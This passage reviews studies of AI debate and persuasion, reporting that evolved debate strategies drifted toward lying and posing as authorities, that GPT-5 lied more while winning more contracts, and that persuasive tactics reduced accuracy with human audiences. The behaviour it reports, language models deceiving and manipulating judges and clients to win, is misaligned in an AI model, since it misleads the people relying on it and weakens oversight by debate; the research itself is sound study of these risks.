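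Reedi and colleagues had two copies of a model read a passage and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, while a third copy judged the debate without seeing the passage. Each debater followed a short written strategy, such as using data, flattering the opponent or lying. The researchers began with 35 strategies in seven families. In each generation, they dropped the worse half of nearly every family and had a model write new versions of the rest. Strategies survived by winning debates in one condition, while in the other, pairs of strategies survived by helping the judge choose the right answer. After 20 generations, the researchers tested the best 15 strategies on new questions.

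The main measure was the generalisation gap, the judge's accuracy on the questions used for selection minus its accuracy on new ones. Reedi and colleagues compared the gaps for three model sizes, each with four different numbers of selection questions. Selecting for persuasion gave a lower gap than selecting for truth in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The largest difference was for the smallest model with three questions, where the gap was −2.3 percentage points for persuasion and 11.7 for truth. The exceptions were the middle-sized model with 100 questions (−0.3 for persuasion, −1.9 for truth) and the largest with five (−2.3 for persuasion, −6.0 for truth).

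A judge who guessed every time would have no gap, so a small gap does not show that a judge is accurate. Still, selection for persuasion often matched or beat selection for truth on new questions. However, some tests used only three questions. The two conditions also differed in whether strategies competed or worked in pairs, so the benefit may come partly from competition.

The kind of strategy that won also changed. In the run that Reedi and colleagues show in detail, strategies based on logic and evidence mostly led, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. In an example from another run, the deceptive strategies had grown into long instructions to pose as a leading authority and claim overwhelming expert agreement. The judge never changed, so it could not get better at detecting deception, whereas in Sperber's account of human argument, listeners improve along with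 speakers. Reedi and colleagues conclude that nobody should select for persuasion alone.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied listeners who could not check what they heard. Language models competed for contracts in 50 scenarios, and a client model chose between them by their statements alone. After one session, each model reflected on it and rewrote its strategy. GPT-5, given no instruction about honesty, went from winning 6 per cent of the time to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent. The models revised their strategies only once, which is hardly evolution, and before revising, all six had already said something false in at least 84 per cent of sessions. Models told to revise their strategies honestly could also win, but their strategies worked less well in new scenarios.

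Belief may still give a speaker some advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) identified the side each model consistently took on various moral and other contested questions. The models then persuaded a judge, also a language model, more often when they defended that side. But another model rated their arguments for the opposite side as better.

Experiments with human audiences have had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people judge debates about passages they had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had language models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people.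 The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In Khan's study, each debater faced an opponent that had read the same passage and was trying to expose its mistakes, while the people in Hackenburg's study heard from only one side.
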